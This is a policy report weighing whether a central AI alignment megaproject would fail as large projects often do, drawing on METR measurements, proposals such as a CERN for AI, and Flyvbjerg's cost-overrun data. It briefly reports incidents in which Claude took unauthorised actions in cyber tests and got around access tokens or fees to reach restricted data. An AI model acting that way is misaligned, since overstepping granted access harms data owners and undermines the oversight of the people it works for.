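# Would a Centralized Megaproject for AI Alignment Fail the Way Large Projects Do?

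## The question, its terms and the form of the argument

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody can check it closely. Companies, universities and government institutes now work on it mostly in separate teams. Some researchers and policymakers want a much larger national or international project, in which one body sets the research agenda and holds most of the money, staff and computing power. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sketched one early version, an "AI Safety Project" modelled on CERN, the European particle physics organisation, and ITER, the international fusion experiment. Projects on that scale tend to cost more, take longer and deliver less than their promoters promised. The question is whether a central alignment project would have the same problems.

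Much of the public talk about giant AI projects is about building powerful AI before a rival does. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, collects examples from American policy, including a 2024 report to Congress that recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that produced the atomic bomb, to race for advanced AI. In February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, spoke of "Manhattan Project 2". A project with this aim succeeds once its sponsor has the system. An alignment project, by contrast, would have to show that a system, whoever built it, does what people meant it to do.

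### Why the question arises now

AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out many-step tasks by themselves, now work for long stretches with little supervision. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures this by their time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the time horizon as the length of task, in hours of human expert work, at which an agent is expected to succeed with a given reliability, such as half the time. METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If that pace held for a year, the time horizon would grow about tenfold.

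Naam (2026) disputes the extrapolation in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares estimates derived from METR's benchmark with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR's update also contains a large exception to the trend. METR's researchers asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Designing evaluations is a large part of alignment research, so the field still needs people to do it, and a plan to hire many of them is not obviously out of date.

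The developers themselves report that their alignment methods are imperfect. On 31 August 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, discussed several incidents in which Claude had taken unauthorised actions on real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed these to a failure of operational security and to two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The testers had deliberately run the models without their cyber safeguards, so the incidents are weak evidence of how the ordinary product behaves. Anthropic still rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 repeated that judgement in September. But Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which makes the fuller case for that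 rating, lists as a limitation that some misalignment may appear only in particular contexts and be harder to find, and more harmful, than the company expects.

### What alignment asks for

A model can score well on a programming benchmark without producing code that people would keep. SWE-bench gives a model a reported fault in real software and runs automatic tests on its repair. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that people who maintain such software rejected half of the repairs that had passed, because the code was of poor quality or broke the software's conventions.

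This case is mild, because the maintainers could read and reject the code, and ambiguous, because the models may have lacked the skill to write it better. Alignment becomes hard when a system can do what people want but does something else that scores just as well, and nobody checks. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports one kind of behaviour that comes closer to this, in which Claude worked around restrictions to reach data that the owners had put behind an access token or a fee. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact, but a reviewer who saw only the retrieved data might well have taken it for good work.

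Alignment therefore has no finishing line that everyone would recognise, unlike a tunnel, whose builders know when it is complete. Other dangerous industries use safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, treats such cases as something to build towards. It acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power is difficult, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

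### Megaprojects, programmes and bigger research budgets

A megaproject is a single project that costs about a billion dollars or more, lasts years and involves many organisations. This definition follows *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (Flyvbjerg, 2014), a survey by the Oxford professor whose data dominate the subject. Flyvbjerg adds that such projects transform their surroundings and affect millions of people, and he considers them different in kind from ordinary projects. His examples include dams, railways, the Olympics, national health computer systems and particle accelerators, so the term already covers big science.

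This report uses "project" in a stricter sense than usual, to mean an undertaking with one deliverable and an end date, such as the Channel Tunnel between Britain and France. A programme consists of many projects that serve one purpose, and its managers can cancel some of them and continue the rest. Flyvbjerg is open to counting the US Defense Department's whole portfolio of major acquisitions, worth 1.6 trillion dollars in 2013, as one very large project, but under the stricter definition it is at most a programme.

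Ordinary growth in research funding is neither centralized nor a megaproject. Suppose a government doubles its grants for alignment, and several hundred research groups each choose their own questions. Some of the money may be wasted, but nobody owes a joint result. Strictly speaking, the effort cannot overrun either, because an overrun is measured against a baseline, which is the cost, schedule and scope that somebody approved at a stated date.

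These distinctions affect how much of the historical record applies. The institution that Ho and colleagues describe would have computing power, engineers and access to advanced models, and would recruit leading experts to study how to make AI systems reliable and harder to misuse. They specify no single deliverable or closing date. The institution is therefore closer to a permanent laboratory running a programme than to a project, although building its data centre would be a project and could go over budget. A government that promised a working alignment method by a fixed year would be taking on a project in every respect, and would invite comparison with other large projects.

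### Overspending, lateness and failure to produce the result

People say a project failed when it spent too much, finished late or never produced what it was for. Flyvbjerg reports that projects are usually counted as successful only if they meet their targets for budget, time and benefits together. His 2014 "iron law" was "over budget, over time, over and over again". He had added "under benefits" by the time of *Introduction* (Flyvbjerg, 2017), the opening chapter of a handbook on megaprojects.

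Flyvbjerg counts a megaproject as a success only if it meets its targets for budget, schedule and benefits, so one that cured a disease a year late would count as a failure. He estimates that about one project in ten meets each target, and multiplies these chances to get one success in a thousand. This assumes the targets are independent, but he also says that delays cause both overspending and shortfalls in benefits. If the same tenth of projects met all three targets, one in ten would succeed. The true rate is somewhere between these two figures.

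Two of Flyvbjerg's cases show that going over budget and failing to deliver the expected benefits are separate kinds of failure. The Sydney Opera House cost 1,400 percent more than its budget in real terms, yet Flyvbjerg grants that Australians do not regret having it. (He does count a hidden loss, because the controversy wrecked the career of its architect, Jørn Utzon, who might otherwise have designed more buildings.) The Channel Tunnel went over its construction budget by 80 percent in real terms, and it gives passengers a fast and convenient service. But its revenues were half the forecast, and a later evaluation that Flyvbjerg cites concluded that the British economy would have been better off without it. A project can therefore produce something that works without delivering the benefit that justified its cost.

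An alignment project could overspend badly and still be worth having. The reasoning is simple arithmetic. Let *V* be the value of a successful result, *p* the probability that the project produces it, *C* the budget and *r* the cost overrun as a fraction of the budget. The project is worth its money if

*p* × *V* > (1 + *r*) × *C*.

Suppose, for illustration, that the budget is 10 billion dollars and success is worth a trillion. If the project stays on budget, it pays for itself if its chance of success is above 1 percent. If the cost triples, the chance has to be above 3 percent. Anyone who thinks the stakes are that high will care far more about *p* than about *r*. But the same arithmetic would justify almost any project with a large enough *V*, and it leaves out what the money could have achieved elsewhere.

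Delay matters more for an alignment project than for a railway. A line that opens three years late still carries passengers, whereas an alignment method is most useful before companies deploy the systems that need it. On METR's trend, a project that slipped by one year would face agents with time horizons ten times longer than its planners had assumed. Naam's figures suggest slower progress, and developers have some control over the deadline. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, in August 2026 while it strengthened its safeguards. But without a long pause, a long enough delay would amount to not producing the result at all.

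That last failure may not be visible from outside. A project could fill a data centre, employ thousands of people and publish good papers without giving developers a method they can rely on. A method that seemed to work but did not would be worse, because developers would rely on it.

### The pessimist's argument

The case against a central alignment project has four premises:

1. Large projects fail often, and in known ways.
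2. An alignment megaproject belongs in the same class.
3. What saved the successful projects would not transfer to alignment.
4. Another arrangement would do better.

The conclusion is that governments should not fund such a project, and it depends on all four premises. Someone who accepts every premise except the claim about a better arrangement has reason to expect the project to be expensive and disappointing, but no reason to reject it, since it may still be the best option available.

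**Large projects fail often, and in known ways.** Flyvbjerg lists recurring causes, among them leaders who lack experience in the field and keep changing, partners with conflicting interests, early commitment to one concept, and ambitions that shift along the way. An investigator can look for each of these in a plan. If large projects failed through assorted bad luck, we could infer little from their record about a new kind of project. The premise would be weaker if the record consisted mainly of overspending on projects that worked, because the pessimist needs to show that large projects often fail to produce their intended results.

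**An alignment megaproject belongs in the same class.** Flyvbjerg's survey finds that planners tend to see their own project as unique, and so learn nothing from other people's. This is a reason to be wary of the reply that AI is unlike anything before it. But a similar price does not make a research effort similar to a tunnel. To challenge the premise, a critic would need to show that the specific causes of past failures would be absent, or much weaker, in an alignment project as its advocates propose it.

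**An alignment project could not reproduce what made other large projects succeed.** Some large projects do succeed, such as the Guggenheim Museum in Bilbao, which met its budget and schedule and delivered its promised benefits. Flyvbjerg and his associates could not find enough successes for a statistical study, so both sides have to argue about this premise from individual cases. Ho and colleagues note that an alignment project might lack access to the advanced models its researchers would need, because private companies own the models and have reason to fear that outsiders would copy them. But they also think that careful limits on access could reduce this risk, and that some research does not need the newest models. A documented success would count against the premise if an alignment project could reproduce its decisive features under present conditions.

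**Another arrangement would do better.** The alternatives include larger grants to independent groups, more research inside the companies, and common rules, for which OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, offers a starting point. Ho and colleagues give a reason to leave researchers where they are: safety work may go best close to the people who build the systems, and a central project would draw staff away from them. They suggest joint appointments as a remedy. On the other side, they note that safety is a public good, which everyone benefits from and each party would rather someone else paid for, so scattered efforts may leave it short of money. The premise would be weaker if the alternatives turned out to fail in the same ways, or to leave undone necessary work that only a central project could do.

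## Proposals for a large central alignment effort

The pessimist's argument applies to a proposal only if the proposal resembles the projects that failed. People who call for a central AI project, even those who all call it a "CERN for AI", can disagree about most of what it would do. Some want a research institute that would borrow its models from companies. Others want governments to build the world's most powerful AI themselves and work on alignment as they go.

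Classifying the proposals by what they would build is most useful because that largely determines what can go wrong. For example, a body could overspend on building data centres or lose access to models it borrows from companies.

### An international safety laboratory

The AI Safety Project that Ho and colleagues describe comes closest to a pure alignment effort. Its staff would study other people's models, so the project would not need to build a leading model itself. Their work would include ways to secure and monitor systems in use.

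Ho and colleagues expect the American and British governments, the leading AI companies and civil society groups to start the project, since perceptions of AI risk vary around the world and these groups already worry about it. Membership would widen later so that developers elsewhere would recognise and use the results. Safety findings would be public, but members could jointly own commercially valuable inventions or license them cheaply, which would give more countries a reason to join. The project would not have to be an intergovernmental body like CERN. Ho and colleagues give no budget and say little about governance beyond the need for exceptional leaders and structures that direct the work at the critical questions.

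The companies' reluctance to share their models hinders some kinds of research more than others. Researchers can design tests for dangerous behaviour, or attack a model to find its faults, through the same kind of online connection that paying customers use. Mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computations inside a model, requires the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up), though Ho and colleagues think an older model might be enough. But if new kinds of misbehaviour appear first in the most capable systems, findings about an older model might not hold for its successor.

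For work that needs the newest models, Ho and colleagues suggest restricting membership and keeping information in separate compartments. Both measures work against the laboratory's purpose. It is supposed to speed up research by letting information move freely among its staff, and it needs a broad membership if developers everywhere are to accept its results. They leave open whether the project would be the most effective way to make progress. Its characteristic failure would be to have good researchers and plenty of computing power but no recent model to study, which would cost little by the standards of megaprojects.

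### An American crash programme

Ho and colleagues cite a call by Samuel Hammond as a precedent for their laboratory, but Hammond's plan would give a government far more power over the companies. Hammond set it out in an essay for Politico and expanded on it in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). The project would have five functions:

1. Bring together the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to disclose their plans in confidence and agree on safety protocols.
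2. Build government-owned data centres with no connection to outside networks.
3. Compel the companies to collaborate on alignment research, and to train and test risky models inside secure facilities.
4. Give academics and other outside scientists a place to study the inner workings of large models.
5. Run a cloud platform on which the government could train AI for its own use.

The cloud platform has little to do with alignment. Hammond includes it to protect sensitive government data and as a hedge against corporate power.

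The Energy Department, or a civilian agency such as NIST, which sets technical standards, would run the project and sort AI research by risk, much as governments classify biological laboratories. Companies could keep developing ordinary products freely. A company that wanted to train a model somewhat more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time, would have to disclose its plans, accept outside audits and keep the weights private. The largest training runs could take place only in the government's data centres. Hammond expected officials to revise these boundaries as the technology changed. They would have had to do so quickly, because every leading model is now far more powerful than GPT-4.

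The data centres would mainly train models well beyond what companies could afford, including some that might be dangerous. Hammond argues that this is the only way to learn what such models can do years before anyone can sell them. Researchers could also deliberately train models to behave badly, which he considers too risky for a private organisation. He acknowledges that the project might produce a superintelligence that nobody could control, but would rather find out in an isolated facility than elsewhere. If alignment turned out to be extremely hard, the project would at least supply firm evidence for shutting development down. Unusually, the project could therefore justify its cost without ever finding an alignment method, though it would also create some of the danger it was studying.

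Hammond put the cost at "several billion dollars". In 2023 that would have paid for a training run at least ten times as expensive as GPT-4's, which cost 200 million dollars by the highest estimate. But in January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a joint venture to spend 100 billion dollars on American data centres, before they had secured all of the money. A government that wanted to stay years ahead of the companies would now need a budget closer to theirs than to Hammond's.

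Under the plan, the government would control the most dangerous experiments but would not have to choose one theory of how to make AI safe. It could fund research through competitions, separate projects like those of DARPA, the US military's research agency, or small organisations that each work on one problem. Hammond wanted existing alignment groups to help set the priorities, or even run the programme, so that it would not duplicate or crowd out their work.

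### A European laboratory that would also build products

Neither Hammond nor Ho and colleagues offer an itemised budget. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research and one of Ho's co-authors, says the idea of a CERN for AI lacks a detailed plan. Juijn, Pataki and colleagues similarly complained in *CERN for AI* (2024) that earlier proposals had left unanswered questions that could determine whether the institution succeeds. They tried to answer some of these questions for Europe, where European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen had called for a research council that would pool resources as CERN does.

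Juijn and colleagues estimate that the laboratory would need 30 to 35 billion euros over three years. Their itemised figure, drawn up in 2024, is 31.5 billion. About 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 processors would cost 13 billion, the equipment that connects them 5 billion, and the buildings, cooling and power systems 6.5 billion. Staff would cost 4.5 billion, enough to pay 3,000 people an average of 500,000 euros a year. Energy and other running costs make up the remaining 2.5 billion. Nearly four fifths of the money would go on construction and equipment, and Juijn and colleagues say that the laboratory is mainly an infrastructure project. The record of cost overruns in construction is more directly relevant to this proposal than to Ho's.

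The proposal set the number of processors to match what the leading companies would have by 2026. That year is nearly over and nobody has built the laboratory, so any new estimate would have to start from what the companies have now.

The computing power would support between three and ten research programmes, each pursuing a different route to trustworthy AI. Juijn and colleagues argue that companies mostly copy one another's methods, so that if one approach fails to produce safe systems, the others probably will too. They name four possible directions:

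- systems that combine neural networks with explicit logic
- systems with a mathematical proof that they will stay within set limits
- systems that imitate human reasoning, so that people can predict what they will do
- mechanistic interpretability

They consider interpretability especially suitable, because further progress seems to require a lot of computing power.

*Building CERN for AI*, published by the Centre for Future Generations in early 2025, sets out how the institution would work. Its staff would do fundamental research into reliable AI, build large models, develop applications and design hardware. The applications might include cybersecurity tools, laboratory robots and software for managing power grids. The think tank would reserve at least 25 percent of spending on computing and staff for fundamental research, because it fears that money would otherwise shift towards work with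 quick results. If that rule covered the whole 31.5 billion euros, the minimum would be about 8 billion. Some of this would pay for work only loosely related to alignment, such as reducing how often models make things up. The laboratory could spend more than the minimum, and the teams building large models would be expected to apply the new safety methods, but it could also follow its plan exactly and still spend most of its money on work other than alignment.

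Each programme would have a director with wide freedom to hire people and award grants. The director would first spend three months defending the plan to the institution's leaders and independent experts, and the programme would end after five to seven years. The think tank would count the laboratory as worthwhile even if only a tenth of its programmes met their goals. Flyvbjerg estimates that a megaproject meets any one of its targets at the same rate, but a portfolio of programmes can still be worthwhile if one success is valuable enough to make up for nine failures.

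Member governments would keep ultimate control. Their representatives would sit on a board that set strategy with advice from two panels of independent experts. The laboratory's leaders would make day-to-day decisions. The founding members would be countries of the European Union and the European Economic Area, along with trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Companies could pay for programmes, contribute staff and data, license models and rent spare computing power, but would have only an advisory role in governance.

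The two documents differ on how much to concentrate researchers in one place. In 2024 Juijn and colleagues wanted a single hub for talent because skilled people were scarce. The later design keeps in-house teams for sensitive work and lets partner institutions across Europe do much of the rest. The think tank says one advantage of this is political, since more countries would receive some of the money.

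Supporters also disagree about the legal form. The Centre for Future Generations rejects a treaty organisation like the original CERN as too slow to set up. It prefers a Joint Undertaking, a European Union structure for partnerships between governments and companies, and notes that the one for supercomputing began work ten months after its proposal. Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, who lead a confederation of European AI laboratories called CAIRNE, want a treaty-based centre. CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* summarises their case that CERN owes its success to independence and stability, and that the European Union's current initiatives fall short of it. The Centre for Future Generations is more hopeful about one of those initiatives, the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), which it thinks could become the research hub in its plan if the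 Commission designs it well. Speed matters a great deal for alignment, but a laboratory partly funded by companies may find it harder to publish results they dislike.

### Joint development of advanced AI

In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), published by the research group Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill proposes that governments build artificial general intelligence (AGI) together and deal with alignment inside that project. He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. He calls the plan "Intelsat for AGI", after the international organisation that set up the first global satellite communications network. Forethought presents the proposal as work in progress, and MacAskill is sure that many of the details are wrong.

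The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the supply of advanced chips. MacAskill leaves out Taiwan to make it easier for China to join later. Each country's share of the votes would match its share of the investment. The United States would have 52 percent, enough to win any ordinary vote alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of nine), so the United States could block any of them but would need at least five other founders to pass one. These decisions include whether to deploy a system, whether to release its weights and what its alignment targets should be. The members would therefore have to agree on an AI's goal even if engineers could make it pursue any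 goal they chose.

One or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, would develop the technology under contract. Members would agree to stop training leading models for AI research outside the project. Countries that did not join but stopped such training would receive cheap access to the technology and a share of the equity. The members would pay for training runs three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, so that nobody else could catch up. MacAskill expects the largest run to cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade if current trends continue, and he doubts that governments would easily agree to spend that much on one project, let alone ten times as much.

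The plan would help alignment mostly by allowing more time for it, and contains no alignment research programme like the European one. A project without close rivals could slow down at a dangerous stage or stop for several months, and MacAskill thinks even short pauses could be hugely valuable. The contractors would have to work out how to use that time. A draft treaty defines a safe system as one that has been extensively tested to minimise the risk of losing control and that cannot help people cause a catastrophe, but the treaty would not provide the methods needed for such testing.

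Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which collects this proposal and related papers by MacAskill, Rose Hadshar and others, explains that the United States would keep so much control because giving other countries real influence over only a few decisions should make the plan more acceptable in Washington and less prone to bureaucracy. Nine governments would still have to agree to spend extraordinary sums together, and then to wait despite strong reasons to proceed.

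Two earlier plans also place alignment inside a project to build advanced AI. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Haydn Belfield's 2025 plan would start with national regulation, add an international inspectorate and controls on advanced chips, and build up to a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. The early steps in Belfield's plan would be useful even if governments never agreed to the partnership.

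### Regulators and inspectorates

Many proposals for an international AI body call for a regulator to tell developers what precautions to take, or an inspectorate to check that they have taken them, rather than a central research project. Ho and colleagues treat such a body as separate from the safety laboratory they propose, and compare it with the organisations that oversee civil aviation and nuclear energy. It would face different problems from a laboratory, because international standards take a long time to write while AI changes quickly, and officials would have to decide which systems were dangerous enough to cover.

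Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) describes an October proposal for an international body that would set standards for containing AI systems capable of cyberattacks and keep a register of serious incidents. The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Developers would at first have to cut such systems off from outside networks and accept independent oversight. The researchers ask developers to adopt strict standards immediately, without waiting for governments. They can ask for this because developers can isolate a system without knowing how to align it. For the same reason, the proposed body would not solve the alignment problem.

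OpenAI's calls in 2026 are harder to classify. In May, OpenAI executive Chris Lehane suggested a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with China as a member. It could grow out of links between the US government's AI standards centre and similar institutes abroad, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). In June, *Built for broad benefit*, a plan for the company by its chief executive and chief scientist (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), went further. It proposed an international organisation that would coordinate the leading AI efforts and could slow development when necessary, as The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reports. In July, Altman described a US-led forum that would set standards, analyse risks and share the technology with those who followed the rules (SiliconANGLE,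 *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards*, 2026).

OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September, proposes compatible national and international standards, common measurements and shared procedures for reporting incidents. It does not propose a central alignment project. OpenAI would leave the rules to an international body but plans to do alignment research itself. The first of the company goals listed in the document is to build an automated AI researcher and work with it on the alignment problem.

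The proposals for a central project also leave much of the research outside the centre. The project Ho and colleagues propose would work alongside the companies, Hammond's would let existing groups shape the agenda, the European plan would send money to partner institutions, and MacAskill's would hire the companies as contractors. Most of them would concentrate computing power and the authority to decide who may use it. The table compares the main types.

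| Type | What it would deliver | Budget | Degree of centralization |
|---|---|---|---|
| International safety laboratory | Research on making AI reliable and harder to misuse | No figure | Moderate: one shared institution, while companies keep their models and their own safety teams |
| American crash programme | Secure data centres, experiments on dangerous models, and shared safety rules | Several billion dollars (2023) | High for the riskiest training runs, lower for research funding |
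| European laboratory | Fundamental research, large models, applications and hardware | 30 to 35 billion euros over three years (2024 estimate) | High for computing power, moderate for research |
| Joint development of AGI | AGI, and later superintelligence, under the control of several governments | No total; training runs 3 or 10 times larger than companies would otherwise fund | Very high: members stop rival training runs, though companies do the work |
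| Regulator or inspectorate | Standards, checks and a register of incidents | No figure; little to build | Central rules, with research left where it is |

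## Cost escalation

Two of the proposals for a central AI project included cost estimates: several billion dollars for Hammond's 2023 plan, and 30 to 35 billion euros for the European laboratory proposed in 2024. Large projects often cost far more than their first estimates. How much this should worry a funder depends on which past projects an AI laboratory resembles and which of its costs can be controlled.

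### Measuring an overrun

A cost overrun is the amount by which a project's actual cost exceeds its baseline cost, as a percentage of the baseline:

overrun = (actual cost − baseline cost) ÷ baseline cost × 100.

*Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018) adds two conditions. Both costs must be in the same year's prices, so that general inflation does not count, and the baseline must come from the same stage of every project compared. The calculation usually excludes interest on loans.

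The size of a cost overrun can depend heavily on the baseline. Suppose a government approves a laboratory at 1 billion dollars, signs contracts for 1.3 billion and finally pays 1.4 billion. The overrun is 40 percent from the approval and 8 percent from the contracts. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues start from the formal approval because they want to know whether the decision-makers had accurate information. Someone judging the builders would start from the contracts.

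*Characteristics of Cost Overruns for Dutch Transport Infrastructure Projects* (Cantarelli, Molin and colleagues, 2012) found that most of the cost growth in roads, railways and other transport projects came before construction began. The average overrun was 19.7 percent between the formal decision and the start of construction, followed by an average underrun of 4.5 percent during construction. An audit of the construction phase alone would therefore miss most of the increase over the original budget.

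Managers prefer to measure overruns from a later budget. The company behind the Great Belt link, between two Danish islands, and the Øresund link, between Denmark and Sweden, objected to the overruns that Flyvbjerg and his co-authors had published. It wanted to leave out design changes that politicians had approved, for example to protect the environment, and to start from a budget drawn up after those changes. *Megaprojects and Risk* (Flyvbjerg, Bruzelius and Rothengatter, 2003) answers that a budget drawn up after legislators have made a decision is no help in judging that decision.

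The managers still had a point that the costs being compared should be for the same project. According to *How Common Is Cost Overrun and Cost Growth?*, a project with a large overrun is almost never exactly the one originally costed, because its design has changed. Part of a measured overrun may therefore have paid for things the original estimate didn't include. On the other hand, measuring from formal approval can understate the overrun. Politicians often commit to a project years earlier, and Flyvbjerg and his colleagues say that overruns measured from that point are substantially higher.

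### The evidence from 16,000 projects

Flyvbjerg has spent three decades collecting such figures. By 2023, when he published *How Big Things Get Done* with the journalist Dan Gardner, his database held more than 16,000 projects from over 20 fields and 136 countries, according to extracts in Friedemann's *Why large projects fail. Especially Renewable Energy*. Slightly under half of the projects met their budgets, and 8.5 percent met both budget and schedule, Gardner says in Mind Tools' *Transcript of clip from Dan Gardner* (2023). Only 0.5 percent also delivered the benefits their promoters had promised. Flyvbjerg's Oxford colleague Alexander Budzier gave almost identical shares for more than 22,000 projects in Project Management Institute's *What 22,000 Projects Reveal About Success and Failure* (2026).

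Half a percent, or one project in 200, is a dismal rate, but it is five times the one in a thousand that Flyvbjerg reached in 2014 by multiplying three rough probabilities. The database also qualifies the "iron law" on cost overruns. The familiar claim that nine projects in ten go over budget comes from a sample of 258 transport projects, of which 86 percent did. In the larger database, which covers many kinds of project, about half did.

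The averages differ widely between project types. The table combines figures from the 2023 database with those that *Survival of the Un-fittest* (Flyvbjerg, 2009) reports for the 258 transport projects. All of them exclude inflation and are measured from the decision to go ahead.

| Type of project | Mean cost overrun | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear waste storage | 238% | 2023 database |
| Olympic Games | 157% | 2023 database |
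| Nuclear power | 120% | 2023 database |
| Rail | 44.7% | 258 transport projects |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33.8% | 258 transport projects |
| Roads | 20.4% | 258 transport projects |
| Solar power | 1% | 2023 database |

Flyvbjerg explains much of this range by how much a project repeats what people have built before. A nuclear power plant has a vast number of specially designed parts that must all work together. Its builders cannot test a rough version first, and the plant produces no electricity until it is complete. A solar farm repeats one small unit thousands of times, and the first panels can produce electricity before the last ones arrive.

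### How a few disasters make the average

An average can hide two very different patterns. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011), in *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think*, examined 1,471 IT projects and found a mean cost overrun of 27 percent, which sounds manageable. But one project in six was an extreme case, with an average overrun of 200 percent. Let *x* be the mean overrun of the other five sixths. Then

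27 = (1/6 × 200) + (5/6 × *x*),

which gives *x* = −7.6. The great majority of projects came in, on average, almost 8 percent under budget. The extreme cases account for the whole of the average overrun.

*How Big Things Get Done* reports more alarming extreme overruns. According to *Why do large projects go over budget?*, a review of the book in strategy+business, 18 percent of IT projects went over budget by more than half, and their average overrun was 447 percent. Even if every other project had landed exactly on budget, the mean overrun would be about 80 percent (18 percent of 447).

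Large cost overruns are the norm for the Olympic Games. In the database, 76 percent of Games overran by at least half, and their mean overrun was 200 percent. The mean for all Games was 157 percent, which implies a mean of about 21 percent for the remaining Games. Host cities should therefore expect to go over budget even if nothing unusual happens, whereas the manager of an IT project will probably avoid a large overrun but runs a small risk of a ruinous one.

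The most detailed study of that risk is *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022). It covers 5,392 projects that companies and US government agencies completed between 2002 and 2014, for a total of $56.5 billion at 2015 prices. It compares actual with estimated cost for 4,677 of them. The median ratio was 1.0, so the typical project cost what its planners had expected, but the mean was 1.8. In the worst case, a small software customisation job budgeted at $1,500 cost $425,000.

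The researchers concluded that the large overruns follow a power law, a distribution in which extreme values become rarer only slowly. Among projects that cost more than twice their estimate, the fitted curve gives the share that cost more than *x* times the estimate as

(*x*/2)^−1.3.

About 41 percent of these projects would therefore cost more than four times their estimate, and 5 percent more than twenty times. Overruns above twenty times would almost never occur under a normal distribution, the bell curve that describes human height. The fitted power law has a finite mean but no finite variance, so a standard deviation calculated from past projects is of little use for predicting the cost of the next one.

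Overruns above tenfold were more common than the fitted curve implies, which suggests an even fatter tail at the extreme end. In *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2025) later compared 23 types of project and found that only IT had a tail so fat that the mean is infinite. The average overrun would therefore tend to keep rising as researchers added more projects to the sample.

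The 2022 study has two limitations as a guide for the sponsor of an AI laboratory. It left out cancelled projects, which probably makes the results too favourable. Its projects were also mostly small. The average estimate was 6.6 million dollars and the largest was 594 million, so none of them began as a megaproject. The tails were similar in the smallest, middle and largest thirds of the sample, but half of the estimates were below 0.7 million dollars, so even the top third consists largely of projects that are very small by government standards.

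The researchers suggest that these tails arise because the parts of an IT system depend on one another. They simulated a system of 300 components in which one randomly chosen component overran and passed its overrun on to every component linked to it. Across 5,000 runs, the total overruns again followed a power law. But the researchers assumed that overruns spread at full strength, and they let the first component cost up to 280 times its estimate. Interdependence could therefore produce the pattern, but so could other causes.

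### Why estimates come in too low

Forecasters mostly blame their errors on technical problems such as poor data, imperfect methods and not knowing what lies underground. Flyvbjerg argues in *Survival of the Un-fittest* that honest errors should include both overestimates and underestimates, and should shrink as the profession learns. In his transport data, the errors were mostly underestimates and did not shrink over 70 years.

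Optimism fits those data better. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the planning fallacy, in which people imagine how their own project will unfold and ignore how long similar ones took. Flyvbjerg accepts this as part of the explanation, but notes that most of the experiments involved simple tasks and no professionals. A professional who has estimated the cost of twenty railways should have learned from them that railways cost more than people expect.

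This leads him to argue that promoters understate costs on purpose to win approval. They compete for limited money, and a candid estimate may lose. Writing about a bus terminal that went over budget, Willie Brown, a former mayor of San Francisco, said that in civic projects "the first budget is really just a down payment". He advised starting to dig and making the hole so big that somebody would have to pay to fill it. Legislators may not mind overruns. *Federal Government Cost Overruns*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, points out that they bring more federal spending to the districts where the work takes place.

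Overruns can also arise when nobody is biased or dishonest. Suppose ten teams propose laboratories that would each cost 10 billion dollars, and their honest estimates are equally likely to fall anywhere between 8 and 12 billion. The government picks the cheapest. The lowest of ten such estimates is about 8.4 billion on average, so the winner will typically overrun by roughly 20 percent even though the estimates were accurate on average. If some teams also deliberately underestimate their costs, the most misleading proposal has the best chance of being chosen. Flyvbjerg calls this the "survival of the unfittest", since the projects that look best on paper tend to have the largest errors.

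These explanations work best for transport, where estimates tend to be too low. They do less to explain IT, where half of the projects met their estimates and the main problem was a minority with very large overruns. Correcting planners' optimism about IT projects would barely improve the typical forecast, which was already about right. A government would gain more from being able to stop a failing project early.

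### Disputes about the data

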